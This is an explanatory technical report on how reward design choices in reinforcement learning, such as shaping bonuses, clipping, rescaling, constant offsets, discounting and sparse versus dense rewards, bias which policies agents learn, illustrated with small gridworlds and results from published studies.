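# How reward design biases what reinforcement learning agents learn

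## What inductive bias means for a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Somebody has to write the reward, or the procedure that computes it, and most tasks allow many possible rewards. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze can give it a reward of 1 for leaving, subtract 1 for every step it spends inside, or reward it for each metre it moves closer to the exit. Agents trained on these rewards can behave quite differently, even though the designer intended the same task. The choice of reward therefore acts partly like an inductive bias elsewhere in machine learning, because it favours some of the things an agent could learn over others.

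### Bias in a learner that predicts

The idea of inductive bias comes from supervised learning, where a learner receives examples with correct answers and has to predict the answers for new cases. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) argues that a learner without bias cannot generalize beyond its examples. It defines bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes this definition and then broadens it.

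Suppose a learner has to fit a curve to the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all three. So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at each point. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Multiplying the extra term by any constant c keeps the fit perfect but changes the prediction at x = 3 to 3 + 6c, which can be any number. The data alone give no reason to prefer one of these predictions. A learner that predicts 3 has used something besides the data, such as a preference for simple formulas, and this is its inductive bias.

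A learner needs some bias in this sense to make any prediction, but a given bias can suit a problem well or badly. Gordon and desJardins cite "no free lunch" theorems that no learner beats another on average over all possible problems, though one may well do better on the problems that come up in practice. They also distinguish representational bias, which determines the hypotheses a learner can express (for example, only straight lines), from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it searches them (for example, straight lines before cubics).

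In reinforcement learning, the hypotheses are ways of behaving. The design of the agent's neural network limits which behaviors it can express, and the reward mostly affects how the learner ranks them and which it tries first. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) likewise count the clipping and discounting of rewards among an agent's inductive biases.

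### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step t, an agent observes the state s of its environment, chooses an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze.

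The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The state value V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and there may be several.

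Learning algorithms differ in what they adjust. Q-learning estimates the action values of the best policy, and after each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the new state and b ranges over the actions available in s′. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly to make actions followed by high returns more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular example, discourages large policy changes in any single update. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with value estimates (the critic) that judge its actions, and soft actor-critic (SAC) also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random.

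### Three ways in which a reward biases learning

This report distinguishes the task objective, which the designer uses to judge the agent, from the training reward, which the agent learns from. When the two differ, the training reward can bias the result in three ways.

- It can change which policies are optimal, so that the best policy under the training reward is no longer among the best under the task objective.
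- It can choose among policies that tie. Every policy that is optimal in training is also optimal for the task, but some that were equally good for the task have dropped out.
- It can change the path of learning. The optimal policies may be exactly the same under both measures, and yet a learner with limited data stops at one policy with one reward and at another policy with the other.

Whether all of this counts as bias depends on the definition. Under Mitchell's definition, a preference among tied candidates is the clearest case, because the task objective corresponds to the examples and cannot distinguish between those candidates. A reward that changes the optimum has a stronger effect, closer to changing the examples themselves. Gordon and desJardins define bias more broadly, as any factor that influences which hypothesis a learner selects, so their definition covers all three.

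A 3×3 grid is enough to show each of them. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A shortest path takes two moves right and two moves down, which can be ordered in six ways. Each of these six paths has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. One wasted move lowers the return to 0.656, so the six shortest paths are all optimal.

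Adding a bonus of 0.001 for the agent's first visit to the centre cell changes which paths are optimal. (The state must now record whether the agent has visited the centre, because the reward depends on it.) Four of the six paths cross the centre on the second move, and their return rises to 0.7299. The other two follow the edge and their return stays at 0.729, so they are no longer optimal. The designer, who only asked for a short trip, loses nothing, because the agent still reaches the goal in four moves.

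A one-off bonus of any positive size makes the same four paths optimal, because no route reaches the centre before the second move or the goal before the fourth, and the four central paths do both that early. Limiting the bonus to the first entry does matter, because if the agent collects it at every entry and it exceeds 1 − γ² (0.19 in this grid), stepping out of the centre and back in again yields a higher return than finishing.

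| Bonus for the centre | Best behaviour | Return |
|---|---|---|
| none | any of six shortest paths | 0.729 |
| 0.001, first visit only | any of four paths through the centre | 0.7299 |
| 0.2, first visit only | the same four paths | 0.909 |
| 0.2, every visit | step in and out of the centre for ever | 0.947 |

In the last row, the optimal behavior changes, so an agent that learns this reward perfectly never reaches the goal. At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.02, so a more far-sighted agent would give up the goal for a much smaller reward.

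Choosing among tied policies is harmless within the task as the designer stated it, but the choice can matter when the task changes, just as the line and the cubic differ at x = 3. If somebody later puts a fragile object on the centre cell, only a policy that runs round the edge is safe. Leaving the bonus out does not make the agent neutral either. Suppose that it knows the exact values and tosses a coin whenever two actions tie. This rule has its own bias, which the bonus would replace with another. The agent takes each of the two edge paths a quarter of the time and each of the four central paths an eighth of the time, so it crosses the centre on half its trips, although two thirds of the shortest paths go that way.

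How learning proceeds is easiest to follow in Q-learning without the bonus, with every estimate starting at zero and α equal to 1. Suppose the agent happens to take the same central path in each of its first few episodes, starting with a move to the right. After the first episode, only the last move has a positive estimate, 1. The second episode gives the move before it 0.9, the third gives the one before that 0.81, and the fourth gives the first move 0.729. If training stops after three episodes, the agent still picks its first move at random, but after four it always goes right, because its estimate for going down is still zero. The true values of the two moves are equal, so this preference comes only from the path the agent happened to try first.

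With the 0.001 bonus, the same agent has a preference at the starting position after two episodes, because the centre is only two moves away and the reward information has fewer steps to propagate back. Designers rely on this effect when they add intermediate rewards. A change in rewards can affect learning without changing the optimal policies. For example, multiplying every reward by ten keeps the optimal policies the same but makes the basic policy-gradient update ten times as large. Potential-based shaping, a family of added rewards, preserves the optimal policies by construction but can still speed up or slow down learning.

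This third influence should fade as the agent gathers more data, at least in simple cases. Q-learning with a separate estimate for each state and action converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate suitably. In the grid, the estimate for the down action would eventually rise to 0.729 as well if the agent kept exploring. This guarantee does not cover agents that learn from few episodes or use neural networks that share weights across states.

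### What a reward is for

Textbooks usually say that the reward should specify what the designer wants and leave the agent to learn how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded only for winning, not for capturing pieces or holding the centre, because a program rewarded for captures may learn to keep capturing pieces while it loses the game. Knowledge about how to achieve the goal belongs in the agent's initial policy or value estimates, where later experience can correct it. On this view, the centre bonus is a mistake even at 0.001, unless the designer cares about holding the centre for its own sake.

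The other answer treats the reward as a design parameter, chosen for its effect on the learner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from evolution. An animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, and evolution shaped them because they helped its ancestors reproduce. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but the animal does not learn from it directly. It learns from more immediate things, such as food, and probably also from play and exploration, which affect reproductive success only indirectly. Singh and colleagues apply the same idea to artificial agents, using a fitness function that scores an agent's whole history and a range of environments the agent might face. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when that particular agent learns from it. Finding it is the optimal reward problem, and the solution need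 not resemble the fitness function.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that giving an agent the same goals as its designer often lowers its performance when the agent is bounded, meaning that its data, memory, planning depth or learning algorithm keeps it from finding the best policy. Most work assumes that the goals should be the same, and Sorg and colleagues grant that this assumption keeps design simple.

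The grid illustrates how that could happen. One of the agents they study plans a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses at random among equally good actions. Suppose this agent has an exact map of the grid and plans two steps ahead. The goal is four moves from the starting corner, so every action scores zero and the agent wanders until it happens to come within two moves of the goal. With the one-off centre bonus, it finds a reward two moves away and walks to the centre, where the goal is within its two-step range. It now takes a shortest path every time. An agent that plans four steps ahead would do so even without the bonus, so for that agent the bonus only breaks a tie.

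Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. If they are right, the two views agree about perfect learners and disagree only about the imperfect ones that people build. The textbook warning also applies to imperfect learners, because the same bonus, if given at every visit and set slightly too high, would keep a capable planner from ever finishing. Which consideration matters more depends on how limited the learner is and how well its designer can foresee the side effects of an added reward, and both have to be tested by experiment.

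## Turning the objective into a training reward

Programmers usually process a task's rewards before an agent learns from them, even when they have no hints to add. In Atari 2600 games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, the natural reward is the increase in score, but a success can earn one point in one game and more than a thousand in another. To train the same program on all the games, researchers clip or rescale the rewards, choose a discount factor and decide what counts as the end of an episode. Each of these choices can change what the agent learns.

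### Clipping

Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] turns every reward above 1 into 1 and every reward below −1 into −1. Suppose option A gives a reward of 10 every ten steps and option B gives 1 every four steps. A averages 1 per step and B averages 0.25. After clipping, A gives only 1 every ten steps, or 0.1 per step, while B is unchanged. A far-sighted agent that learns to maximize the clipped reward therefore chooses B and gets a quarter of the unclipped reward it would have gotten from A.

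The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games with the same settings, used this clipping. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that most Atari games have few nonzero rewards between −1 and 1, so a clipped agent maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets. This does no harm in Pong, where no reward exceeds 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but clipping makes their rewards equal. A clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts, whereas an agent that learned from the true scores hunted them and scored higher.

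Clipping helped in Time Pilot, a game from the same experiments. The unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to looking about a dozen seconds ahead. The distorted reward partly made up for this short horizon, as Sorg and colleagues would expect for a bounded agent.

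Squashing is a gentler alternative that keeps large rewards larger than small ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the agent learns h(Q) instead of the action value Q, where h is a function that compresses large numbers. But squashing adds its own bias when outcomes are random, because the agent averages the squashed values. If h(x) = √x, to take a simple case, a guaranteed reward of 4 has a squashed value of 2. A coin toss between 0 and 10 is worth 5 on average, but its average squashed value is about 1.58, so the agent wrongly chooses the guaranteed 4.

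Other transformations are designed to favour risk-taking. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) lists one for DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation games. To encourage exploration, it squashes rewards and then multiplies gains by 5 and losses by 0.3, so a gain counts about seventeen times as much as a loss of the same size.

### Scale and PopArt

Rescaling the rewards doesn't change which policies are best, but it does change the size of the learning updates. When the values that a neural network has to predict double, its errors and the weights in its last layer double too. Updates to the earlier layers depend on the product of the two, so van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that these updates quadruple. They measured the typical gradient size of a DQN-style agent in each of 57 games. With raw rewards, the sizes for 95% of the games spanned more than six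 orders of magnitude, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping the rewards reduced the span to almost four orders of magnitude.

Their own remedy, PopArt, reduced it to less than two. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns that the network is trying to predict, and trains the network on normalised returns. If n(s) is the network's output for state s, the value in the original units is

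V(s) = μ + σn(s)

Changing μ and σ would by itself alter the value of every state, including states about which the agent has learned nothing new. PopArt therefore corrects the weights w and the bias b of the last layer at the same moment:

w′ = wσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Suppose a large reward moves μ from 0 to 50 and σ from 1 to 100. Before the change, a state with an output of 0.3 had a value of 0.3. The correction changes its output to −0.497, which keeps its value at 50 + 100 × (−0.497) = 0.3. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how much the correction matters by training a network to predict numbers up to 1,023, with a target of 65,535 once in every thousand examples. Normalisation without the correction led to large errors on the ordinary numbers after each spike, and PopArt avoided most of them.

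On Atari, PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score, relative to human play, was only +0.4%, while the mean difference was +34%, because scores rose sharply in some games and fell sharply in others. Removing the clip changed the task the agent was solving as well as the size of its updates.

Hessel and colleagues isolated the effect of reward scale in a much smaller problem. Nine states stand in a row, and the agent starts in the middle. A move to the left gives a reward of −1, and a move to the right gives 2d/9, where d is the distance from the left end. Reaching either end finishes the episode, and reaching the right end gives a further 9. They trained 20 copies of A2C, a common actor-critic method, for 5,000 steps each at γ = 0.8 and multiplied all the rewards by various constants. Performance fell quickly when the constant was much larger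 or smaller than 1, although the best policy was always the same. With PopArt, the agent did better across several orders of magnitude of reward scale. Retuning the learning rate for each scale would also have worked in a problem this small, but they add that it is not enough in larger ones.

Recent evidence is less favourable for very small rewards. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, scaled the rewards in Catch, a game of catching a falling ball with a paddle, and scored agents from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 and A2C with PopArt scored 0.996. With rewards divided by 1,000, both scored near zero. Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, scored at least 0.8 over this whole range. It normally carries a memory between updates, and when Luo reset that memory after each one, the rule no longer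 worked well with rewards below the normal scale.

### Constants and the end of an episode

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step looks as harmless as multiplying, and sometimes it is. Over an episode of L steps, the constant adds this amount to the return:

c(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to every reward changes every policy's return by the same amount if all episodes have the same length, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends, where each return changes by c/(1 − γ). But if the agent can affect the episode length L, a positive constant gives it an incentive to prolong the episode, and a negative one gives it an incentive to finish.

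The 3×3 grid from the previous section can illustrate both. As before, the goal is four moves from the start, reaching it gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the cell below the start is now a pit that ends the episode with no reward.

| Constant per step | Goal in four moves | Pit in one move | Wandering for ever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | goal |
| +0.05 | 0.901 | 0.05 | 0.5 | goal |
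| +0.2 | 1.417 | 0.2 | 2 | wandering |
| −0.2 | 0.041 | −0.2 | −2 | goal |
| −0.4 | −0.647 | −0.4 | −4 | pit |

Reaching the goal stops being the best choice once the constant exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 here and about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A constant below about −0.3 makes entering the pit the best choice, because it ends the losses three moves sooner than reaching the goal would.

Software can add such a constant without anyone intending it, for example by subtracting the average reward. In one such method, reward centring, the agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward and learns from the difference between each reward and this estimate. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method only for tasks that never end. It warns that in a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step, subtracting the average would make every reward zero and every policy equally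 good.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward cannot change which policy is best, but it can make learning much harder. Naik and colleagues show why with a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 once per lap, an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. They share an offset of 100, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, and only the small differences between them matter for choosing actions. A learner whose value estimates start at zero has to learn the offset separately for each state, and errors in the offset can hide those differences.

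Their main experiment used a queue, in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 while a limited number of servers are free. They made five versions of the task by adding a constant of −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and subtracted the constant when they compared the results. Ordinary Q-learning learned at substantially different rates in the five versions, whereas Q-learning with centring behaved much the same in all five. Without centring, the learned values also grew from about 27 at γ = 0.9 to about 1,434 at γ = 0.999, while with centring they never exceeded 0.51.

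The delay can be very long in large problems. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes an Atari game with large negative rewards at every step, where an agent whose values started near zero could need 500 million frames to make its average value accurate. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) used reward centring as a starting point for rewards in cooperative driving.

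Designers also decide which events end an episode. Many Atari agents are trained with episodes that end when the player loses a life, even if the game continues. The agent's return then excludes any points it could earn on the remaining lives, so losing the first life is as bad for the agent as losing the last. This encourages caution, but it can also stop an agent from giving up a life when doing so would raise the final score.

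A signal can affect learning even if it doesn't change which policy is best. Luo hid the end-of-episode signal from A2C in Catch, though the game still restarted as usual. The agent's score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007, and a false signal every 29 steps restored it to 0.992. In the usual form of Catch, the ball falls at a steady speed whatever the agent does, so hiding the signal probably impaired value learning without changing how the policies rank. Disco103's performance barely changed when it lost the same signal in a small version of Breakout, so this sensitivity depends on the learning rule and the task.

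### Discounting as a preference

If an agent can receive a reward of 1 now or 2 ten steps later, the later reward is worth 2γ¹⁰ now, so the agent waits only if γ is above 2^(−1/10), or about 0.933. The later reward is worth 0.70 at γ = 0.9, so the agent takes the 1 now, and 1.20 at γ = 0.95, so it waits. A designer who cares about the total reward always wants it to wait. Discounting can also reproduce the mistake that clipping caused earlier. If each option gives its reward at the end of its interval, the agent prefers B to A even with unclipped rewards when γ is below about 0.71.

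An agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Tasks that require the agent to gather information first are especially sensitive to γ because observing lowers reward now and raises it only later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values information for its own sake with one that values only reward. At γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically in a diagnosis task and a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs) because the horizon was too short for the observations they needed. At γ = 0.99, the planner that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the bandit task. In a third task, which has a single observation action, both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

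A longer horizon is not always better. In the nine-state chain, Hessel and colleagues found the best results with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 and worse results on either side. The rewards partly explain the worse results at higher γ. Next to the right end, stepping back gives a reward of −1 and stepping forward again gives at least 1.3, so at γ = 0.99 going back and forth forever has a higher return than finishing. This is the problem of the positive constant again, although the task wasn't designed to show it. But the agent also did poorly at γ = 0.95, where finishing is still the best policy, so there the discount must have affected how well the agent learned.

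### Discounting as protection against overfitting

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains one way a lower discount can improve learning. In its setup, an agent estimates how its environment works from a limited sample, then plans as if the estimate were exact. The designer judges the agent with an evaluation discount γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a lower γ, which shortens its horizon. Small errors in the estimated transitions add up over a long plan, so a longer horizon gives the agent more opportunity to exploit patterns in the sample that don't hold in the environment.

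They make this precise by holding the rewards fixed, letting the transitions vary in every possible way, and counting the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transitions. At γ = 0, if no immediate rewards tie, the only such policy takes the largest immediate reward in each state. The set never shrinks as γ rises. For γ close enough to 1, in all but trivial cases, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, a large share of the |A|^|S| total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Lowering γ therefore restricts the policies a planner can reach, much as limiting a polynomial's degree restricts the curves a learner can fit.

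The loss from planning on the estimate then has a bound with two parts. With n samples for each state and action, rewards between 0 and R and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_eval − γ)/[(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] √(log(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ)/(2n))

where |Π_γ| is the number of candidate policies. The first part is the price of short-sightedness, and it vanishes when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the price of limited data, which shrinks as n grows and rises steeply with γ. If γ_eval is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor in front of the square root from 20,000R to 200R but raises the first part from 0 to 90R. No policy can earn more than 100R in this setting, so the bound is too loose for choosing a γ. It does predict that the best γ lies somewhere in between and rises with the amount of data.

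Jiang and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, evaluating the plans at γ_eval = 0.99. With 5 to 50 short sequences of experience, the best planning discount averaged less than 0.65 and rose with the number of sequences. Choosing γ by cross-validation, in which the agent plans on part of the data and tests the plan on the rest, came close to the best fixed value at each sample size. *POMRL* (2022) reports that prior knowledge of the transitions lengthens the best horizon in the same way as extra data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the same trade-off when it limited the planner by adding random actions or allowing only simpler policies, instead of lowering the discount.

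Many agents never estimate a model and learn values directly. For these, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exact equivalence. Temporal-difference learning moves the value of a state in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). With γ_e as the evaluation discount, the same error can take the form

(γ/γ_e) [(γ_e/γ)r + γ_eV(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_e − γ)/γ)V(s)]

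The first three terms in the bracket are the usual error at the discount γ_e, with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, exactly as a penalty of λV(s)² would, with λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ). The factor in front slightly reduces the learning rate. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore the same as keeping 0.99, adding a penalty with λ = 0.05, multiplying the rewards by 1.1 and dividing the learning rate by 1.1. Such penalties are a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise.

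The equivalence also suggests that a lower discount factor should help less when the agent visits states unevenly. The agent applies the penalty only to states it visits, so rarely visited states, where its estimates are worst, receive the least correction. In 4×4 grids, Amit and colleagues found that lower discount factors helped most when data were scarce and covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the environment. They then trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and judged them by their undiscounted return. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps, though results varied widely between robots.

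With an accurate model, this advantage disappears and only the loss from short-sighted planning remains. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that cannot see the full state. It also notes that a few states can be enough to make a long horizon necessary, which is an argument for letting the discount vary by state.

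### Fixed settings against learned ones

Hessel and colleagues tested how much of this a designer has to set by hand. Their adaptive agent used PopArt instead of clipping and learned its own discount factor, γ. After each update, it used new experience to check whether a slightly different γ would have led to a better update, judged by undiscounted rewards, and adjusted γ accordingly. In the nine-state chain, the agent started with a poor γ of 0.95, lowered it, and matched the best fixed discount. The agent also learned how many times to repeat each action and processed the raw screen using a network with memory.

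They trained it on the 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game, and replaced one component at a time. Changing the components separately makes it possible to distinguish the effects of the reward from those of the other components.

- **Reward size.** Learning from raw rewards went very badly, even with an optimiser and a limit on gradients that should have given some protection. PopArt was far better, and clipping was better still. In a few games, such as Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy and PopArt did much better.
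- **Discount.** Without discounting, the agent did very badly overall, though in Bowling it beat the strongest agents of the time. The learned discount did slightly better than the tuned one. Its horizon rose to about 1,000 steps or more in some games, including Robotank, and shrank during training in others, such as Surround.
- **Action repeats.** Repeating every action four times, the usual Atari setting, did slightly better than learning the number of repeats. An agent without repeats kept up for the first 100 million frames and then stopped improving.
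- **Observations.** The network with memory, reading the raw screen, did better than the usual shrunken grey images.

The last two results concern how the agent acts and what it sees, but action repeats also affect how far ahead the agent looks at a given discount. At γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 decisions covers 400 frames if the agent repeats each action four times, but only 100 if it does not. Hessel and colleagues therefore note that the discount must be adjusted when the number of repeats changes, or the agent's horizon, the size of its returns and the best learning rate will all shift.

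Next, they tested the complete adaptive agent and an agent with all the usual Atari settings on 28 simulated control tasks, without retuning either. They changed only the parts of the networks that had to fit the new inputs and actions. On average, the adaptive agent did much better than the agent with the Atari settings. It also beat the average of an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, though the tuned agent won on a few.

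This is good evidence that settings tuned for one set of tasks can fail on another, but it is hard to tell which setting was at fault because they all changed together. Clipping cannot have distorted the objective here, since every reward in these tasks was already between 0 and 1. The fixed discount, the lack of PopArt, the fixed repeats and the treatment of observations could each have contributed. The Atari comparison is therefore a better guide to the individual choices. There, clipping was the only fixed setting that clearly outperformed its adaptive replacement, even though it changes the objective. Hessel and colleagues suspect that rewarding the frequency of scoring suits many Atari games. A designer would have to check whether this bias also suits any new task.

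## Choosing between sparse and dense rewards

Before clipping, scaling or discounting a reward, the designer has to choose how often the reward should differ between better and worse behaviour. A sparse reward rarely does, for example because it gives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. A dense reward varies from step to step, for example by rising as the agent gets closer to the goal.

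An agent may never find a sparse reward. In the 3×3 grid, an agent that moves at random has a 2.3% chance of reaching the goal in the minimum of four moves. In a 10×10 grid, the minimum is 18 moves, and the chance of reaching the goal in that many is about one in 1.4 million. If the only reward is at the goal, the agent will usually wander for much longer than 18 moves before it has anything to learn from. It can start learning on the first move if every move towards the goal earns a reward.

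But a dense reward contains the designer's guess about how to do the task, which can be wrong. Most drone-racing agents learn from a progress reward, which is the decrease in distance to the next gate since the previous step. When an obstacle blocks the way, the drone has to fly away from the gate first, so it gets a negative reward and makes up the loss only later. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) argues that this discourages detours and tactics such as blocking an opponent.

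Researchers trained simulated drones in pairs on a sparser reward than progress along the track: 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the opponent and 50 for finishing a lap first, with penalties for crashes and sharp turns. This reward is sparse only by the standards of drone racing, since drones can earn it at every gate. These drones raced better than drones trained alone on progress, especially on tracks with obstacles. They also beat drones trained against an opponent on progress plus a bonus for overtaking, so the presence of an opponent doesn't explain the whole difference.

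### The minimum-time reward

Two sparse rewards are common in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls them the goal-directed reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the on-step reward, which is the same nonzero number at every step. In the minimum-time version of the on-step reward, that number is −1 and only reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses least by arriving as soon as possible. This reward counts as sparse even though the agent receives it at every step, because it is the same everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to go.

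If the agent arrives on step L, its return is

goal-directed: γ^(L−1)

minimum-time: −(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ)

For any γ between 0 and 1, multiplying the goal-directed return by γ, subtracting 1 and dividing by 1 − γ gives the minimum-time return. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, even when the trip length L depends on chance. In the 3×3 grid at γ = 0.9, a trip of four moves returns 0.729 under the goal-directed reward and −3.44 under the minimum-time reward, and a trip of five returns 0.656 and −4.10. Without discounting, the rankings differ because every successful trip returns 1 under the goal-directed reward, however long it takes, while the minimum-time return is −L.

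The minimum-time reward has two weaknesses. If anything besides the goal ends the episode, the agent may prefer it to the goal, as with the pit in the previous section. The reward also gives the agent no incentive to slow down or stay at the goal. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that minimising the time of first arrival typically leads to full-throttle control. To fix this, it requires the agent to match several goals in a row.

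### Reaching for a target

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the minimum-time reward with two alternatives on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must move its fingertip to a target. The target is larger in the easy version than in the hard one. They trained 30 agents on each formulation, using SAC with the same settings throughout.

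| Formulation | Reward per step | End of episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | on reaching the target at near-zero speed |

Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and next fastest with the contact reward. The minimum-time agents learned more slowly and their progress varied more, but they performed best after training. Vasan and colleagues ran every trained policy for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps and measured how long it took to reach the target and how long it stayed there. The minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they also stayed there longer.

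On the easy version, agents trained on the minimum-time task earned about as much guiding reward as agents trained on that reward, and on the hard version they earned more. But agents trained on the guiding or contact reward did poorly on the minimum-time task, mainly because they struggled to come to rest on the target.

The contact and minimum-time rewards give about the same incentive for speed. At the experiment's discount of 0.99, arriving after 20 steps instead of 60 is worth about 27 points under either reward, assuming the agent stays in the target once it arrives. The difference in speed more likely arose during learning. A contact agent that reaches the target early spends most of a 1,000-step episode there, while a minimum-time agent starts a new attempt and gets more practice at the approach. The contact agent also has to learn to stop in the target. Vasan and colleagues changed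 the reward and the rule for ending episodes together, so their results cannot show how much each contributed.

A more recent comparison kept the episodes the same and found no difference at the end. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to align crystals. The agent sees the pattern of spots that a crystal makes when it scatters x-rays, and turns the crystal by up to ten degrees about each of two axes. It succeeds if it brings a chosen axis of symmetry to within five degrees of the beam in at most 50 steps. The dense reward on step t was

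R_t = 100(d_{t−1} − d_t)/(d_0√t)

where d_t is the angle left to the nearest target and d_0 is the angle at the start. The sparse alternative was −1 per step. Both added 100 for reaching the target.

The √t in the dense reward makes early progress worth more, so it also favours short routes. An agent that covers the angle evenly in four steps earns about 70 for progress, and one that takes nine steps earns about 52. In five runs with each reward on a cubic crystal, agents learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end of training. One would expect this if two rewards favour much the same behaviour and the learner has enough data. Oppliger and colleagues kept the dense reward for their main experiments because it was faster and more reliable.

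### Time limits and early success

Whether an agent can learn from a sparse reward depends on how often it succeeds before it has learned anything, and the designer can influence this by setting a time limit on each attempt. A long limit gives the agent more time to find the goal, but it also lets an agent with a poor policy get stuck where it learns little.

Vasan and colleagues treated the time limit as a setting of the learner, whereas many benchmarks make it part of the task. When the limit ran out in their minimum-time tasks, the arm moved to a new starting position, but the target stayed where it was and the episode continued. The limit can therefore change without changing what counts as success. They also subtracted a penalty for the time a reset takes. With a reward of −1 per step, a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, an agent that runs out of time three times and then succeeds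 in 25 steps has a return of −385.

They measured how often an untrained policy, choosing random actions, hit the target in 20,000 steps under various limits. They used Reacher and Ball-in-Cup, in which the agent must swing a ball on a string into a cup. The number of hits varied greatly with the limit, and agents learned better under limits that produced more hits. This led to their rule of thumb that an average of ten hits per 20,000 steps is enough.

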